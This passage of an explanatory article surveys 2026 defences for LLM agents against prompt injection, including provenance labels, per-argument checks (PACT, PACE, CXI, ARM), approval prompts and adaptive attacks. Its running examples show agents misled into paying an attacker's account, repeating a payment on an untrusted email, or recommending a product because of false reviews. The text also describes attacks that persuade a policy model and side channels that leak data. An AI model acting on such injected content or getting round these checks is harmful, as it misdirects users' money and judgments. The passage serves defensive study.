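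Code review may not solve this, because a reviewer might approve a copied package after checking that it builds and passes its tests, but without reading all its documentation. The approval is a decision to use the code, and the company shouldn't treat it as an endorsement of every instruction and account number in the files.

A better rule would label individual files instead of whole repositories. The company could keep outside packages, customer files and agents' notes untrusted, and trust files its own developers wrote. FIDES could then hide the untrusted files in variables and leave the rest of the repository readable. The rule would still miss outside text that a developer had pasted into a trusted file, because GitHub records who committed the text but not where it came from.

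## Checks on single tool-call arguments and the attacks that remain

A purchasing agent often has to combine trusted and untrusted data in one tool call. Suppose Harlow sends a genuine invoice that includes a request to write "Order 2291" on the payment's memo line. The agent takes the account number from the supplier register and the memo from the invoice. The company trusts the register, but Harlow could have written anything on its invoice.

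### Why one label per call is too coarse

If the software gives the whole payment one label, the untrusted memo makes the payment untrusted, and the software blocks it even though a memo can't redirect money. If the company responds by allowing untrusted payments, the agent can also pay the stranger, because that payment has the same label. A rule that uses only the combined label can't allow one payment and block the other.

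*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this and proposes checking each *argument* (a value passed to the tool). Its system, PACT, gives every argument a role. A *target* determines where something goes, a *command* is something the tool will run, a *credential* grants access, and *content* is text the tool only passes on. Two more roles cover arguments that select an object or change how a tool behaves. Untrusted data may fill content but not a target, so PACT would accept Harlow's memo and reject the stranger's account.

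FIDES policies can already set a separate requirement for each argument, as Kolluri and colleagues explain, although Fan and colleagues describe FIDES as making one decision for the whole tool call. PACT mainly adds a systematic way to choose the requirement for each argument.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, PACT stopped all the attacks and completed 46.4% of ordinary tasks. CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed only 30.9% of tasks, while an undefended agent completed 59.8%. The test measures usefulness better than security, because the undefended agent resisted 24 of the 27 attacks. In a separate controlled test, switching off tracking between calls reduced the share of attacks stopped from 100% to 80%, because untrusted data could then pass through another tool and lose the record of its origin.

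### Provenance and permissions in PACE

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, combine provenance for each argument with permissions taken from the user's request. PACE checks a call just before it runs:

1. It freezes the call so that nothing can change the arguments during the check.
2. It compares each argument with values the agent has already received. If the account number matches one in a note, PACE links the argument to the note and to the recorded data behind it.
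3. A *path check* looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to an unsafe action, and proposes a way to cut it. In practice this usually means blocking the call.
4. An *effect check* compares what the call would do with permissions derived only from the user's request. These can limit the purpose, arguments and budget, and they expire.
5. PACE carries out the decision and records the result for later checks.

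The design has two versions. PACE-C enforces both checks and has the stronger guarantee. The researchers tested PACE-P, which can run a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it. In the Harlow case, the path check could block the payment to the stranger, but PACE-P might still allow it if the permission covered the invoice without specifying which account to pay.

The researchers made this compromise because the path check alone reduced task completion on AgentDojo from 76.8% to 13.6% in a test on 1,167 cases. The effect check alone stopped all the AgentDojo attacks in that test and allowed 64.6% completion. Most of the measured protection therefore came from comparing calls with the user's request, and the researchers found no security benefit unique to the full combination.

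Across eight benchmarks and three model families, PACE-P had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most effective group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defence and 8.1% of the time with PACE-P, while task completion fell from 73.8% to 72.1%. PACE can recognise some encoded copies of a secret, but it misses paraphrases, translations and information split into pieces.

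### Authority for fields, effects and repeated actions

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls it "authority laundering" when data that should serve only as evidence gains the power to choose or trigger an action. For example, an agent may use a test log to identify the file that caused a failure, but the log shouldn't be able to mark a repair as approved.

The proposed system, CXI, accepts only trusted data or a *typed release* in a protected field. A typed release is a value that trusted code has checked and cleared for that field. For example, the code might check that a path in the log refers to a permitted file and clear it for the file-path field. This is a narrow form of endorsement, so the agent still couldn't use the path to choose a command. Other outside text, such as Harlow's memo, can go in a field that carries it purely as data, but it becomes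 untrusted input again if another agent reads it.

Checking every field can still miss an attack. Suppose a stranger emails the company to say that the payment to Harlow failed, and the agent pays the invoice again. The account, amount and memo are all correct, but an untrusted email caused the second payment. CXI therefore requires permission for the call itself, and uses up that permission when the call runs. For patches, database commands and similar content, it also requires approval of the exact change they would make. A hash ties all these permissions to one action, so the agent can't reuse them for another.

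CXI also has to establish what influenced each field. With an open model, it can generate a protected field separately, from a prompt containing only trusted data and releases cleared for that field, so untrusted text can't influence the value directly. The faster versions that Santos-Grueiro tested exclude less. With a closed model, one call reads the untrusted text and separate calls fill in the protected fields, but the company can't inspect the provider's system.

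In 192 constructed cases, requiring the model's output to have the right format stopped none of the unauthorised actions, while CXI blocked them all and allowed every legitimate action. In another set of 20 attacks, a simplified check of argument provenance stopped 12 and CXI stopped all 20.

Santos-Grueiro also ran a coding agent on 400 tasks. The agent completed 231 safely, and no unauthorised action ran. Of the other 169 attempts, 73 produced output that the software couldn't read, 61 lacked an authorised change, and 35 made an authorised change that didn't complete the task. "Unauthorised" here means in breach of CXI's own policies, so the result doesn't show that those policies were right.

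### A graph of calls, data and fields

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which records provenance as a graph. The graph has nodes for tool calls, the data they return and individual fields within that data. Its edges show which call produced each item and which later call used it. As with Denning's join, a call is only as trusted as the least trusted data it descends from, however many steps back.

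Fields within one record can have different trust levels. For example, a contact's name might come from the company and the email address from an outsider. ARM can let the agent use the name without letting it send anything to the address. It also records refused actions, because a refusal can influence what an agent does next.

ARM blocked the attack in each of three hand-built scenarios, taking less than a millisecond per check. A simpler monitor, which accepted any value that had appeared earlier in the session, missed all three attacks. The scenarios show what the graph can represent, but not how often ARM would block legitimate work. Somebody also has to assign trust levels to individual fields, or each field inherits the level of the whole record. The graph covers only one session, so the company would also have to save the history behind the March note to stop the Harlow payment in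 April.

### Four integrity properties

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler. A compiler should preserve the meaning of a program, and an agent's actions should likewise carry out what the user intended. They divide this requirement into four properties:

- **Instruction integrity.** Every action results from an authenticated user's instruction, or from outside instructions the user chose to trust.
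- **Data flow integrity.** Values in tool calls go only where their provenance permits, including in later sessions.
- **Judgment integrity.** Outside text can't distort the agent's conclusions.
- **Tool integrity.** A tool does what its description promises and has no hidden effects.

The Harlow payment is a failure of data flow integrity. The employee ordered a payment and the payment tool worked correctly, but the account number should not have been allowed in that field.

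Qu and colleagues scored eleven defences by examining their designs. A "full" score means the defence provably enforces the property, and a "partial" score means it helps but an attacker could get around it.

| Defence | Instruction | Data flow | Judgment | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |
| Progent | Partial | Enforced where a policy applies | None | None |
| DRIFT, TaskShield | Partial | Partial | None | None |
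| PromptArmor, PIA-Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| IronClaw, SeClaw, SecureClaw | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| SafeClaw-R | Partial | None | None | Partial |
| NemoClaw | None | None | None | Partial |

The defences in the last three rows protect OpenClaw, an agent whose users install add-ons written by other people. Attackers have planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in its public collection. Sandboxing limits what such an add-on can reach, but can't stop it from misusing access it legitimately needs.

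CaMeL received full marks, but its developers demonstrated two side channels that could leak information, including one that used errors, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). Even a company that ran CaMeL inside NemoClaw would have some protection for three of the properties but none for judgment.

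### A false product review

Suppose an employee asks the agent to read customer reviews and recommend one of three valves. The maker of the worst valve has posted several false reviews saying that it ran for a year without leaking. After reading the reviews, the agent recommends that valve, and the employee orders it.

No check on tool calls would stop this. The agent had permission to read the reviews, and a recommendation is only text. It would correctly be labeled untrusted, but so would a good recommendation based on honest reviews. Hiding the reviews from the model would make the task impossible. When the agent places the order, the choice of valve has come from the employee, so every argument is trusted. A confirmation prompt would show the right supplier, account and price.

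Qu and colleagues express judgment integrity as a condition on the agent's conclusion *J*:

*J*(*q*, *d*) = *J*(*q*, *d′*)

Here *q* is the user's request, *d* is the outside data, and *d′* is the same data with irrelevant text added. Text counts as irrelevant if it doesn't change the correct answer. This definition works well for empty praise, such as a line in a research paper saying that experts consider the paper the best in its field. A reviewing agent should reach the same verdict with or without that line.

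False facts are harder to handle. The condition requires the agent to ignore the invented reviews, because they don't change which valve is best, but the agent can't do that reliably without knowing which reviews are false. Qu and colleagues present judgment integrity as a target and accept that no current method guarantees it. Meanwhile, the company can limit the damage by letting the agent choose only among valves its engineers have tested.

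### Writing the policies

Someone has to decide what each argument may do. For CXI, Santos-Grueiro wrote policies for 24 kinds of action with a total of 149 fields, and 141 tests for the code that checks values. A first audit found 18 problems, nine of them serious, including missing limits on where values could go and approvals that accepted ordinary text. Santos-Grueiro fixed them, but a company with its own tools would have to repeat the work.

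PACT can write these rules automatically from tool descriptions. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role 87.1% of the time and identified the right provenance 77.4% of the time. Wrong roles mostly blocked legitimate calls, while some provenance errors gave untrusted data too much trust. Argument names are an unreliable guide because "query" might be harmless search text in one tool and a database command in another.

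Policies are easiest to maintain for a small, fixed set of tools. Kim and colleagues rank agents that can use arbitrary tools as the most flexible, but nobody can write every rule for such agents in advance. Progent has a language model write its policies and update them as the agent works. This saves effort but gives an attacker another model to mislead.

### Counting approvals

When a policy can't decide, a person usually has to. Kolluri and colleagues designed Prudentia to make this happen less often. With the model o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). Part of the reduction comes from letting the user endorse data once. Prudentia doesn't offer a similar option for releasing secrets, because whether a release is appropriate usually depends on the recipient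 and the situation.

These counts leave out tasks the agent failed to complete. In most failed runs, the agent kept trying actions the policy blocked, so a real user would have seen more prompts than were counted. The tests also had no real users, so they didn't measure whether people would notice a bad request.

People who see many prompts tend to start approving them without reading. Prudentia shows fewer prompts, which should help, but each endorsement can cover more data, so a careless click may do more harm. An attacker can't stop the prompt from appearing, because fixed rules trigger it, but might influence its text. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the data's labels and origin, which the attacker can't change. For Harlow's payment, a prompt showing that the account number came from an unsigned web page would be much more useful than one showing only the eight digits.

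Some approvals would be necessary even with perfect labels, because an agent using only trusted data can misunderstand a request and pay a genuine invoice that the user didn't mean.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

Most tests use attacks written before the defence existed, but a real attacker can study the defence first. Narisetty and colleagues cite earlier research on twelve defences that relied on detecting or resisting planted instructions. Reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of them, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

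Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. Their adapted attack tried to persuade the model that updates those rules to permit a harmful action. They ran the tests three times with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B:

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
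| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adapted attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Progent's protection held in this test, but it never reduced the overall rate to zero, and it used about 15 times as many model calls. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower for the adapted attack because wording chosen to mislead the policy model made the attack less persuasive to the agent itself, so the lower rate probably doesn't mean that Progent handled it better.

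PACE-P also held up in a small adaptive test. An automated search used one model and had 50 attempts per target. It found successful attacks on 21 of 30 targets when the agent had no defence and on none when PACE-P was running. With only 30 targets, the true attack success rate against PACE-P could still be as high as about 11%.

These results support only the limited guarantee that fixed checks can stop actions outside a user's permissions, even when an attacker adapts to the checks. All 30 targets in the PACE test were actions outside those permissions. Neither test covered an attacker who works entirely through permitted actions, as the false reviewer does. Narisetty and colleagues also didn't test CaMeL or FIDES, so their results don't show how well provenance labels resist attack.

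### Whether better models will make the checks unnecessary

Newer models resist planted instructions better than older ones. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer prompt-injection failures than a production model from four months earlier. Santos-Grueiro found that explaining the policy in the prompt can also help. Given a choice between authorised and unauthorised values, four closed models chose an unauthorised one in 85 of 400 cases, but never did so after the explanation was added.

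If this progress continues, a company might reasonably prefer a careful model to a gate that blocks legitimate work and needs constant maintenance. A model's decision can also depend on context, whereas a fixed rule treats every untrusted account number the same way, even if the number is correct.

Supporters of fixed checks reply that a defense with a low failure rate can still fail against someone who keeps trying. For Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, Narisetty and colleagues cite an attack success rate of 4.7% after one attempt and 63.0% after 100. Shim and colleagues add that a model can't reliably enforce a rule if it has to read an attacker's text to decide whether the rule applies. They tested this with requests for private data that contained no injected instructions. Moving the final check outside the agent's conversation reduced leaks in one of their attacks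 from 52.2% to 0.5%, although a separate model still had to compare the private records with the proposed output.

Supporters of fixed checks have the stronger case on payments. The stranger's page contained no instructions for a better model to resist, and the April note no longer showed where the account number came from. A more careful model might check the supplier register before paying, but a rule on the account field can require that check every time. A better model is more promising for the valve recommendation, because no argument in the order is forbidden and the result depends on how well the model and the employee judge the reviews.
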